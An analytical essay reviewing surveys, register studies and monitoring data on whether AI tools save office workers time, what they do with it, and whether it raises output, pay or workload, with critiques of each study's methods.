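If workers turned 2% of their hours into extra output, sales per employee would rise by about 2%, but few executives have noticed any rise. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment.

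These data are good by the standards of business surveys. Central banks helped to recruit the panels in three of the four countries, and the American and British organisers checked by telephone that participants held the positions they claimed. Participants in those two panels were unpaid. Still, an executive who says that AI had no effect may only mean that they didn't see one. A firm's sales per employee change with prices, demand and staffing, often by more than 2% in a year, so a gain of ten minutes per person per day, building up over three years, would be hard to notice. If staff spent the saved time polishing documents or taking a longer break, sales would not change.

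The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and by 2.25% in the United States, which is still less than one percentage point a year. They expected employment at their firms to fall by 0.7%, while American employees expected a rise of 0.5% at theirs.

The consulting firm McKinsey found gains at more firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Of these, 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's profit (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant. Among organisations that used AI, the share expanding it across the business rose from 38% to 44% over the year.

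In the same survey, 80% of people who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. Both percentages can be right, because an hour saved on email raises profit only if the firm then sells more or spends less. McKinsey advises companies on reorganising around AI, so it has an interest in presenting the gap as one that reorganisation can close.

The mix of firms probably explains part of the difference between the two surveys. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, while Yotzov and colleagues aimed for representative samples. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows how much adoption figures depend on whom researchers ask. At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms had adopted AI, 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms whose leaders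 said they had adopted AI. The first figure counts every firm equally, while the last weights firms by their number of staff, so large companies influence it more.

### The productivity J-curve

National statistics are also hard to interpret. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), reports that American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so generative AI can't have started the acceleration. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far.

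In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) believes that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, reported Furman's earlier guess that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. That is roughly a quarter of what the economy would have gained if all the hours saved in the quarterly survey had become output.

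One explanation for such weak results is the productivity J-curve, the idea that a major new technology first lowers measured productivity and raises it later. Suppose a firm takes three of its 100 employees off their usual work to train colleagues and redesign procedures around AI. Its measured output falls by 3%. If the three had built a new office instead, accountants would have counted it as investment and therefore as output. They record the redesign only as a cost, so productivity appears to fall even though the firm has made something of lasting value.

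Later, the new procedures let the same 100 people produce 5% more than at the start. Measured productivity then grows faster than true productivity, because the statistics leave out the earlier investment that helped produce the gain. Plotted over time, the dip and rise in measured productivity look like a J. In offices, the uncounted investment includes the time people spend learning the tools and building agents, about 4.7 hours a week in the survey by Hinds and colleagues.

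*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a study of manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, found the same pattern, with AI harming productivity and profits at first and bringing gains later. But those firms were changing production lines and buying robots, which disrupts work far more than a drafting tool does. Furman sees a similar mixture today: most firms have hardly started, some are losing time while staff experiment, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the theory, thinks the American economy has already reached the "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

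### Hidden gains or small gains

Weak productivity figures fit the J-curve, but they fit equally well if AI simply saves little time. Syverson and his co-authors found that, with other technologies, the figures can understate productivity for more than a decade, so the question may not be settled soon.

Measuring firms' investment in training and reorganisation directly would help more, because the J-curve can hide no more output than firms put into that investment. In the Northeastern survey, about a third of AI users had received formal training from their employer. If most firms only hand out licences, there is little hidden investment and no reason to expect a surge later. But informal learning also counts as investment, and nobody has measured it well across the workforce.

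Researchers could also follow the same firms for several years. If the J-curve is right, firms that reorganise early should fall behind similar firms and then overtake them. If the gains are small, the two groups should stay close together. Well-managed firms tend to adopt new tools first and would probably have grown faster anyway, so the best evidence would come from companies that introduce AI to their offices in a random order.

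Comparisons between industries are easier to make but less conclusive. Syverson found that sectors using more AI had larger increases in their contribution to productivity growth, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Leaving out retail, whose contribution rose a lot despite little AI use, more than doubles the correlation. He admits that dropping an inconvenient sector puts the analysis on "thin statistical ice".

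The recent growth may also have other causes. Output per hour has risen, but total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together, has grown little, as Fortune (2026) reported. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for hours or for how intensively firms use their capacity. This weakens the case that the gains from earlier AI investment have begun to appear. It doesn't refute the J-curve, because unrecorded investment lowers measured total factor productivity as well.

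Forecasts show the same disagreement. Yotzov and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. They also cite Briggs and Kodnani's estimate that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. If labour makes up about 60% of costs, saving 2.17% of work hours is worth about 1.3% of total factor productivity, which is already about twice Acemoglu's maximum. Either his estimate is too low, or many of the hours that workers report saving do not lead to more output.

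## What workers do with the time they save

A person who finishes a report an hour early can write another report, work on a different part of the job, take on duties that exist only because of AI, improve the report, rest, or go home. This choice helps explain why savings of about 2% of working hours need not increase firms' sales. It also affects whether AI reduces the total time spent on busywork, because the organisation gains nothing if a worker saves an hour on one useless document and spends it on another.

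| Use of the saved hour | When it is busywork | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same task | When nobody needs the extra pieces | More documents, replies or visits |
| Other tasks in the job | When those tasks add little | More time on those tasks |
| New tasks created by AI | When they neither improve the work nor protect anyone | Duties that did not exist before |
| Better quality | When readers would not notice the difference | Readers' judgements |
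| Rest during paid hours | Never | Less active work in the same paid day |
| Going home | Never | Fewer hours worked |

Rest during paid hours, known as on-the-job leisure, is good for the worker but gives the employer no extra output, unless rested people work better or stay in the job longer.

### What Danish workers expect to do

The largest study of this question comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected survey answers from about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They then linked the answers to monthly government records of each person's pay, hours and occupation. The respondents worked in 11 occupations whose tasks suit AI chatbots: clerical work, teaching, accounting, journalism, programming, financial advice, legal work, marketing, human resources, customer support and IT support.

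Only about 22% of the people invited to the survey took part. The researchers checked whether this distorted the results by randomly varying the prize, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner, in a draw open to everyone who finished the questionnaire. Larger prizes raised the response rate by a few percentage points, and chatbot use was about the same whatever the prize. Reluctant participants therefore don't seem to differ much from willing ones.

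Among users who said that chatbots saved them time, 85% said they used it for other tasks, about 30% for more of the same task, 7% for breaks and 6% for leisure. These add up to more than 100% because people could choose several answers.

Humlum and Vestergaard describe these answers as what users did with the time, but they had asked people what they "expect" to do if a chatbot saves time on a task. Someone who expects to start the next task may read the news instead. The question also had no option for using the time to do better work, even though 53% of users reported elsewhere in the survey that chatbots had improved the quality of their work.

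Among customer support workers, 37% expected to do more of the same task, compared with 15% of teachers. A plausible reason is that a support agent who finishes early usually has another customer waiting, while a teacher has a fixed number of classes. Office clerks, who handle a lot of routine documentation, were close to the average, with 86% choosing other tasks and 5% choosing breaks.

When workers say they spend the time they save on "other tasks", we can't tell whether those tasks are busywork. A clerk who drafts letters faster would give the same answer whether they used the time to sort out a customer's problem or to fill in a form that nobody reads.

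### New duties that came with AI

Chatbots also gave some people more to do. At workplaces that did not encourage chatbots, provide them or train staff to use them, 12% of users said AI had increased their workload. About 5% were doing more of the same tasks and 8% had taken on new kinds of task, with some reporting both. At workplaces that did at least one of these three things, the share with new kinds of task was 17% or 18%.

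Humlum and Vestergaard asked people to describe the new tasks in their own words and sorted the answers. Of the tasks that involved AI, about 42% were producing content, such as drafting marketing copy or looking for patterns in data, 35% were reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about 26% were fitting AI into how the workplace operates. Some tasks belong to more than one group.

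The 35% is the most likely place to find new busywork, but much of it isn't busywork. Checking an AI's draft of a report is necessary if a client needs the report and useless if nobody does. Compliance includes useful precautions, such as keeping confidential files out of a chatbot, but could also include guidelines that staff never open. It was especially common among people whose employer had trained them in AI, perhaps because the training created these duties, or because cautious employers both train their staff and impose more rules.

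Chatbots also created new work for 4% of people who had never used one. Among teachers who had never used one, the figure was 10%, and the new work was mostly monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI. Detecting AI-written homework has no teaching value, but a school may have little choice if it wants its marks to be meaningful. Either way, these teachers are worse off, because they have extra work and no time savings to offset it.

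People who reported larger time savings were also more likely to report new tasks, which may have absorbed some of the saved time. The researchers counted tasks but did not measure how long they took, so a new task could mean ten minutes a month on a usage policy or an hour a day correcting drafts.

### No change in pay or recorded hours

Humlum and Vestergaard also checked the questionnaire against pay records. In the same occupation, chatbot users earned about 9% more than non-users if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% more if it did not, but these gaps predated ChatGPT. The study therefore used difference-in-differences to compare how pay and hours had changed for users and non-users since November 2022. By December 2024, the average differences were close to zero, and the results rule out effects larger than 2% on pay or hours. Even users who reported saving more than an hour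 a day had no detectable change in earnings.

The average user reported saving about 3% of working hours, or 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. The data rule out the possibility that employers passed all of that on as higher pay, or that users took it all as shorter recorded hours, but some of it could have gone into either. The hours come from an employment register that the tax authorities compile, which probably doesn't capture small changes such as leaving early on a Friday.

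Employers did not appear to use the time saved to cut staff. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed in line with those elsewhere, to within 2%.

The one change in the records was that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support and office work. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points more than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots could be helping people into better jobs, but changing occupation often brings a raise anyway, and most of the comparison group had not switched.

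An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), gave much more prominence to the time saved. It gave modest time savings of 2.8% as one reason pay had not moved, and estimated that workers received only 3% to 7% of their productivity gains as higher earnings. Its pay records ended in June 2024 and ruled out effects above 1%. The 2026 version adds six months of records, rules out only effects above 2%, and puts more weight on how work was reorganised. The estimates in both versions centre on zero, so the higher limit does not mean that AI's effect has grown.

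The 3% figure now appears in an appendix, with the calculation. People reported the time they saved on days when they used a chatbot by choosing one of three brackets, counted as 7.5, 37.5 and 90 minutes. The researchers spread this saving over all working days, so 37.5 minutes is 7.8% of working time for someone who uses a chatbot daily but 1.6% for someone who uses one weekly. Average savings ranged from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals, so a typical teacher had only about 17 minutes a week to spend on something else.

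### Korean workers who may be resting

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a study funded by the Bank of Korea, reached a different conclusion. Suh and Oh surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked for total hours at work and for hours actually worked, leaving out breaks and idle time. They also asked how much generative AI had changed the weekly time each of a worker's main tasks took.

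On average, people who had used generative AI in the previous week reported working 3.8% less because of it. About half of them had saved almost no time, some had saved more than 20%, and a few now took longer.

Suh and Oh also asked people how much they produced now, counting their output before using AI as 100. If people put the time they saved back into their work, those who saved more should have tended to increase their output more. But the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Adjusting for age, education, occupation and industry made no difference.

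From this, they infer that workers mostly spend the saved time on leisure while at work. They calculate that leisure's share of users' time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points. They think this is because many employees have a roughly fixed amount to produce, so someone who finishes early has little reason to start on more.

This is a reasonable account of many salaried jobs, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. It shows that people who saved more time did not produce more than people who saved less. The correlation would also be zero if AI had raised everyone's output by 10%, however much time they saved, so it doesn't show that output stayed flat. The way people use AI can also hide a gain. A marketer who uses it to write twice as many adverts in the same hours reports higher output and no time saved, while a colleague who writes as many as before in half the time reports time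 saved and no extra output. Both have become more productive, but together they lower the correlation.

The reported rise in leisure is also smaller than expected from the time saved. If users had been active for 90% of their time at work and stayed there just as long, a 3.8% cut in active work would have raised leisure's share by about 3.4 percentage points, but the reported rise is 1.3 points. Users may have worked shorter days, or the two averages may not cover quite the same people and hours.

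More than a third of users (36.1%) said they now produced less than before, which is hard to explain if people simply rest once their usual work is done. Of these users, 40% blamed their own inexperience with AI. Others may have misunderstood the question, which asked about "individual output volume", and left out whatever the AI had produced. If so, the output figures are unreliable, and no statistical adjustment would fix them.

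### Fulfilling and unfulfilling tasks

Suh and Oh also asked whether each task gave people a sense of personal fulfilment or achievement. If AI took over the drudgery, people would spend a larger share of their time on work they find fulfilling, even if they produced no more. In their results, that share rose in some occupations and fell in others, and the researchers give no overall figure.

A likely reason is that people save time mostly on one task, which accounted for about 70% of a typical user's total savings, so the outcome depends on whether they liked that task. The largest savings were in problem-solving and data analysis (11.8%) and in developing educational materials (9.8%), which many people probably enjoy more than paperwork.

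Suppose a teacher spends ten hours a week on lesson materials and five on forms. If AI cuts the time spent on lesson materials by 9.8%, they take about nine hours, and forms rise from 33% to 36% of the total. The teacher saves about an hour, but the remaining work is duller on average. People usually hope AI will have the opposite effect, although unfulfilling work isn't always busywork.

People who saved more time reported a larger improvement in job satisfaction, even after the researchers allowed for changes in output. The effect was small. Each percentage point of time saved was associated with an improvement of 0.039 points on a scale from −5 to +5, so the average saving of 3.8% corresponds to about 0.15 points.

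### Why the two studies disagree

The Danish researchers asked people directly, and few said they expected to take breaks. The Korean researchers found no link between time saved and output, and inferred that workers were resting. The first method probably understates rest, and the second probably overstates it.

The Danish figure for rest is probably too low, because people may not want to tell a survey run by the national statistics office that they use AI to take longer breaks. In the Korean study, useful work can look like rest. If a manager writes a report faster and uses the saved time to train a new colleague, measured output may not change, because training is hard to express as a number relative to 100.

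The studies also measure different things, since the Danish figures are shares of people and the Korean ones describe time. Someone who saves an hour, spends ten minutes of it on another task and chats for the other fifty can truthfully choose "other tasks" in the Danish survey. If many people do this, 85% of users could be spending some of their saved time on other tasks even though most of the saved minutes go to rest. The Danish sample also covered only occupations that suit chatbots, while the Korean one included drivers and farmers.

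Records of what people did suggest that they use the saved time in more than one way. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, users worked a quarter of an hour less outside their regular hours, which was only part of the time they saved on email. The logs did not show how they used the rest. Clinicians with AI scribes may have used roughly half of the time they saved to see more patients. Clinics have patients waiting, so clinicians have an obvious use for a free half-hour, which many office workers do not.

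### Programmers who did more coding

The best evidence that people don't simply fill the time they save with overhead comes from software development. In June 2022, GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, began selling GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code. It is a different product from Microsoft 365 Copilot. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2025) started from the activity records of about 187,000 developers and followed them for up to two years. GitHub supported the research financially, and one of the researchers worked there.

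GitHub gave the tool free to people who maintained its most important public projects, while most others had to pay $10 a month after a trial. It ranked the projects with a secret formula and set a cutoff. Developers just inside and just outside the cutoff should be much alike, so the researchers compared the two groups, a method called regression discontinuity.

For developers with free access, coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of all their activity, or about 12%. Project management fell by 10 points, or about 25%. This category includes discussing and assigning bug reports, reviewing other people's code and planning what to do next. If developers tended to spend saved time on coordination and paperwork, project management's share should have risen.

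The researchers counted logged actions, such as uploading code or closing a bug report, and did not measure hours worked or saved. Two articles from MIT nevertheless describe the results in terms of time. Eastwood, in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*, reports that developers initially spent 44% of their time on coding and 37% on project management. LaMontagne, in *Beyond Productivity*, concludes that they reinvested their saved time in coding.

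Coding can also become a larger share of a developer's activity without increasing. Suppose a developer logs 44 coding actions, 37 management actions and 19 others. If 10 of the management actions disappear and nothing else changes, coding rises from 44% to 49% of the total. Hoffmann and colleagues report similar results when they use absolute counts, which makes a real increase in coding more likely.

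The direction of the change is more credible than its size. In the first year, about 10% of developers just outside the cutoff tried GitHub Copilot, compared with about 16% of those just inside. The 10-point fall in project management is an average over everyone inside, including the 84% who never used the tool. If the whole fall came from the users, they would have had to cut project management by about 62 points on average, more than the roughly 40% of activity it made up to begin with. The records may miss some use of the tool, as Hoffmann and colleagues suspect, or one person's use may have spared fellow maintainers some work. The two groups may also have differed in some other way. By the later part of the two years, the effects had also shrunk to about 2.5% for coding and 8% for project management.

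Even if developers really did less project management, they did not necessarily do less busywork. Those with free access worked on projects with about 17 fewer collaborators than the usual 22, and asked others for fewer reviews. Some of the exchanges they skipped must have been a waste of time, but in others an experienced programmer would have been teaching a beginner. Open-source developers are also freer than most employees to choose what they work on, and surveys show that they prefer coding to administration. However, the results were similar for developers who used a company email address, who were probably working as part of their job.

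### When AI speeds up the paperwork instead

GitHub Copilot speeds up coding, which is a programmer's core work. Office drafting tools often speed up the routine documentation around the core work, and that could change the result. An October 2024 draft by Hoffmann and colleagues contains a model that helps to show why. A worker divides a fixed amount of time between core work and management. With slightly simplified symbols, the time spent on management is

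m = T / (1 + k·p^(1−σ))

Here T is total working time, p is the time a unit of core work takes, and k reflects how much the worker values core work relative to management. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the worker switches between the two when the relative time they take changes.

In a 40-hour week with k = 1 and p = 1, the worker spends 20 hours on core work and 20 on project management. AI then halves p, making core work quicker. If σ is 2, management falls to 13.3 hours because the worker shifts time to core work. If σ is 1, it stays at 20 hours. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 23.4 hours because the extra core work needs more management. The observed fall in project management fits a σ above 1.

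If AI halves the time a document takes and nothing else changes, then with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2, the worker spends 26.7 hours on documents instead of 20, and less time on everything else. The same model that explains why programmers do more coding would predict that office workers do more paperwork. This may not happen, because the model assumes that people choose their tasks and value all of them, and few people value forms. The programmers' experience is therefore weak evidence about what happens when AI speeds up busywork.

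### What the other work was worth

None of these studies measures the value of the work people did in the time they saved. The Danish researchers know that people expected to do "other tasks", but not whether an hour on those tasks was worth more than the hour saved. The Korean output question covers only quantity, so useless reports would count as much as useful ones.

Hoffmann and colleagues come closest to measuring the value of what workers do with the time they save. Developers with free access to an AI coding assistant tried programming languages that pay about $1,683 a year more on average, and their projects had 34% fewer critical security flaws. The pay figure describes what those skills could earn on the job market, not the value of the code. Fewer flaws are a real benefit, but that result covers whole projects and doesn't isolate the work done in the saved time.

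Flat earnings in Denmark could mean that the extra work was worth little, or that employers kept the benefit. To find out which, researchers would have to track the tasks workers do in the hours they save and ask the people who use the results what they gained.

### Polls by companies and news outlets

Newer polls cover more recent tools but are less rigorous. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 Americans in full-time computer-based jobs in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*, 26% of those who used AI put the saved time into extra work, and 46% said they were expected to handle more after starting to use it.

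In *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks*, Royle describes research by Zoom, the video-meeting company. It found that people are getting back about 30 minutes a day, and that some run errands or exercise in the middle of the working day. Zoom sells AI tools for meetings, so it benefits if people believe AI lets them skip meetings.

The polling company Gallup found that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). That fits the Microsoft trial, in which workers spent less time on email but not in meetings.

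Whether workers can use the time they save to go home early may depend on their rank. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most ordinary workers disagree with their bosses that AI has shortened the day. Managers can often leave when their work is done, but many employees have to stay until a set time. *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) describes another survey, which found that heavy AI users spend up to 90 minutes more at work a day. People with too much to do have the most reason to use AI, so this doesn't show that AI lengthened their day.

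Several of these figures, such as Hubstaff's 26%, are shares of people, but the burden of busywork is measured in hours. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all the time saved. If those workers spent their saved time at home and everyone else did more paperwork, more than half of the saved hours would become free time, but a poll that counted people would show only 9% of workers going home early.

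## Whether faster work brings more work

A worker who saves an hour only partly controls how it is used. Colleagues may send more messages, and a manager may ask for more reports. The worker may also start on jobs that previously didn't seem worth the effort. All of this raises the number of documents an organisation produces, and when documents have many readers, a small rise is enough to cancel out the time saved.

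Offices leave some work undone because it would take too long, such as writing minutes for a ten-minute chat or combining weekly summaries into a monthly one. When AI can do either in a minute, somebody may decide to have it done. Some of these added tasks will be useful, but people usually skip the least valuable work first, so many of them are probably busywork.

If managers overestimate how much time AI saves and raise targets accordingly, the working day gets longer. Suppose AI cuts the time each report takes by 10%, but a manager believes the saving is 20% and raises the target by 25% to match. The reports now take 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125 times as long as before, so eight hours of work become nine. This mistake is easy to make. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

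### Parkinson's law and the washing machine

The idea that work grows to fill spare time is older than office computers. In *Parkinson's Law*, an essay for The Economist, Parkinson (1955) wrote that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion". His first example was an elderly lady with nothing else to do, who can spend a whole day writing and posting one postcard.

People now mostly use Parkinson's law as advice about setting tight deadlines. In *Revisiting Parkinson's Law*, the writer Cal Newport recounts that he knew it that way too, until he reread Parkinson's essay and found a second layer of meaning. Most of the essay is about the British civil service. Parkinson argued that officials want subordinates, not rivals, and that they make work for each other. An overworked official hires two assistants, each of whom later hires two more. Seven people then do what one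 did before, and all are busy because they draft, amend and discuss one another's papers. Parkinson pointed out that the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569 between 1914 and 1928, while the navy's large warships in commission fell from 62 to 20.

The essay was satire, and one navy's staffing figures can't establish a law. Still, it describes how an organisation can fill its time with paperwork while everyone in it is busy. Parkinson's officials needed new staff to produce that paperwork, but an office with AI could produce it with the staff it already has.

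The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan wrote in her 1983 book *More Work for Mother* that washing machines, vacuum cleaners and modern stoves made each household task much easier but did not free American housewives from housework. Families began to change their clothes more often and to expect cleaner floors and more varied meals. Housewives also began washing laundry that their households had once sent out, while the new stoves saved work for the men and children who used to fetch fuel. The sociologist Joann Vanek found that full-time housewives did a little over 50 hours of housework a week in both the 1920s and the 1960s.

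An office version would be a manager who used to accept a three-line update and now expects two pages with a chart, because everyone knows AI can produce them. The longer update isn't necessarily a waste, since a client may value the chart, just as people value clean clothes. It is busywork if the three lines would have served readers just as well.

Housework did eventually take less time. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated that working-age American women spent about 12 fewer hours a week on it in 2005 than in 1965, a period in which many women took paid jobs. One possible explanation is that household appliances saved time only once people had something better to do with it. If so, faster tools may add less work in offices where everyone has a backlog of valuable work than in offices where people need to look busy.

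### Eight months at a technology company

The closest look at these processes with AI comes from Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor there. They studied an American technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025 and published initial findings in Harvard Business Review in February 2026.

Ye visited the company regularly, watched people work and sat in on meetings. She also conducted more than 40 interviews across departments, asking people to walk her through their work and say what they now attempted that they would not have tried before. She told Counts, in an interview for the university, that the two researchers had no fixed hypothesis about whether AI would add or remove work.

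The researchers found that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more of the day, often without being asked. Employees did jobs that would previously have gone to a colleague or not been done. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings, or in the evening when an idea came to them. They also multitasked, for example by reviewing code or attending a meeting while AI worked in the background.

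Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes the Harvard Business Review article on employees "reviving long-deferred tasks" because AI could handle them in the background. This is what one would expect if people used to skip tasks that took too long. But the employees had to keep checking the output and switching between a growing number of open tasks. Willison, a programmer, reported the same in his own work. He gets a great deal done but feels nearly drained after an hour or two.

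Ye was most surprised by the contrast between how people described a particular session with the AI and how they described their work as a whole. They spoke of momentum and of being able to do more during a session, but some said that overall they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. She warned that managers may come to treat the extra effort as normal, which pushes people to do still more.

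A study like this is good at showing how AI adds work, because Ye could see people type prompts over lunch and ask them about it. Survey respondents who say that AI gave them more work rarely explain why. The study also shows that work can expand without managers ordering it, which a study of official targets would miss.

One company can't show how common this is. Staff at a technology firm are unusually keen on AI and often free to choose their own projects, while a claims handler can't decide to take on a colleague's cases. The study also had no comparison group, so employees might have become busier without AI. The 200-person company may have been growing, launching a product or short of staff during those eight months. Ye could ask people in interviews what had changed and why, which helped, but people are not always right about the causes of their workload. The published findings don't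 include hours, so they can't be compared with the savings measured elsewhere. They also don't include how much of the additional work was useful.

### What employers come to expect

Ye's warning about rising expectations has some support in a much larger survey. Lazer and colleagues asked American workers whether their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available. Of those who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, 66% said yes, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people do.

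Managers may well raise their demands when they see AI spread, but high demands could also lead to more AI use. A demanding employer may push everyone to use AI, and overworked people have more reason to try it. The two groups of workplaces also differ in other ways. Those where almost everyone uses AI probably include many technology firms, which might have raised their expectations anyway. In the same survey, 74% of workers in information and technology said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% in hospitality and other services.

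Both answers also come from the same person, who has to judge how many colleagues use AI and what the employer wants. Someone under pressure to keep up may be more likely to notice colleagues using AI. The question also covers any change since AI became available, whether or not AI caused it. The 25% in workplaces with few users suggests that many employers demand more for other reasons.

The difference of 41 percentage points is too large to dismiss, but we can't tell from it how much AI contributed. Researchers could learn more by following the same workplaces for several years and checking whether expectations rose before or after most people began to use AI.

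The Hubstaff poll, in which 46% of AI users said they were expected to handle more, has the same weakness. Hubstaff's *AI Is Saving Employees Time* (2026) also claims that the saved time brings neither relief for employees nor added output for employers. A poll of employees can't establish the claim about output, because most of them don't know what their employer's output is. Hubstaff sells time-tracking software, so it gains if employers worry about how employees use the saved time.

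### Monitoring data on 163,638 employees

In March 2026, the press reported that time spent on email doubles once people start using AI. The figure comes from ActivTrak, a company that sells employers software that records which programs and websites their employees use and for how long. It also sells analysis of those records.

ActivTrak's annual report (2026) covers 443 million hours of activity by 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations between 2023 and 2025. Over that period, the average workday shrank by 2%, from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44 minutes. Time in programs that ActivTrak classes as productive rose by 5%, to 6 hours 36 minutes. Time in meeting, chat and messaging programs, which it calls "collaboration", rose by 34%, to 52 minutes a day.

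The email figure comes from a smaller group of 10,584 AI users at 376 companies. ActivTrak compared the 180 days before each person began using AI with the 180 days after. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and in business management tools by 94%. Time did not fall in any category. ActivTrak concluded that "AI does not reduce workloads", and called the data unambiguous.

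These figures are quite ambiguous because ActivTrak reports no comparison group for them. People choose when to start using AI, and they may do so just when their work is changing. A new team leader, for example, may suddenly get far more email and try AI to cope. A new employee's email also grows during the first year as more people learn their name. ActivTrak could have compared adopters with similar people who had not started using AI. It did compare users with non-users on another measure, and found that users' daily focus time fell by 9% while non-users' hardly changed.

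Collaboration time rose by 34% across all employees in two years, or about 8% per half-year. Among the 10,584 AI users, it rose by 5% over about half a year after they began using AI. This rough comparison suggests that AI users' collaboration time grew no faster than everyone else's.

That 5% is also hard to reconcile with the 145% for chat, since ActivTrak's definition of collaboration includes chat. If meeting time did not fall, chat must have made up less than 3.5% of collaboration time at the start. That is under two minutes out of 52 a day, very little for people who work at computers.

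The way ActivTrak averaged the changes might explain the mismatch. Suppose one person's time on chat goes from 2 minutes a day to 10, a rise of 400%, while another's goes from 60 minutes to 50, a fall of 17%. The two percentages average to a rise of 192%, although the total time fell from 62 minutes to 60. ActivTrak does not explain how it calculated its figures, so this is only a guess. If it did average percentages this way, the doubling of email may come mainly from people who had hardly used email before.

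The amount of AI use also seems too small to have had such an effect. In *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption*, an article for ActivTrak's website, Altemus (2026) reports that 57% of AI users spend less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, which is under five minutes in an eight-hour day. A person could draft several emails in that time, but it is hard to see how this would double the time they spend on email.

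Press coverage made the result sound firmer than it is. Newport, in *Why Hasn’t AI Made Work Easier?*, praised the before-and-after method for giving "clear insight into what changed" and feared that AI was failing to lighten office work, as email, mobile computing and video-conferencing had. If the averages are sound, the method does show what changed, but not why. Burleigh (2026), in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*, wrote that workers had sacrificed focused time to fit in the longer routine tasks. But the 9% drop she cited in the length of focused sessions covers the whole sample from 2023 to 2025, including people who never used AI.

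### Up to 90 extra minutes a day

ActivTrak published *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) on 29 October. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), the company analysed 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September. The average workday was 7.6 hours for people who did not use AI and between 8.4 and 9.1 hours for groups of people who did, a gap of 48 to 90 minutes.

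This analysis does have a comparison group, but it compares different people at one point in time instead of following the same people from before they used AI. Tech Times UK notes that people who already work long days may be more likely to take up AI. Someone at a computer for nine hours also has more chances to open a chatbot than someone who works part-time.

A "workday" here runs from the first activity on the computer to the last, including any breaks. If a person sends one prompt at nine in the evening, as some of the Berkeley employees did, the recorded day may grow by three hours even though the work takes a minute. Wilkins described the 7.6 hours as an "active workday", but they include time when the person wasn't working.

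The heaviest AI users may not have the longest workdays. ActivTrak found that heavy users did 18 minutes more after-hours work than non-users, and that after-hours work made up 32.3% of their day, against 31.9% for non-users. If these are shares of the full workday, non-users worked about 2 hours 25 minutes after hours and heavy users 2 hours 43 minutes. A heavy user's day would then be about 8.4 hours, the bottom of the range for AI users. Lighter AI users would account for the 90-minute gap, which would be unexpected if AI itself were lengthening the day.

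ActivTrak's own earlier figures support the same conclusion. *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) divided 120,620 employees into stages by how much they used AI. Those at the deepest stage worked shorter days on average (6 hours 46 minutes) than those at the stage below (7 hours 5 minutes). Altemus concluded that deep use goes with shorter days, not "an endless treadmill of overwork".

| ActivTrak's release | Who it compared | Result |
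|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI users and non-users | Users' workday 8 minutes longer |
| March 2026 | 10,584 users, before and after starting | Email time up 104%, chat up 145% |
| Mid-2026 | AI users and non-users among 120,620 employees | Users' productive time 17 minutes longer |
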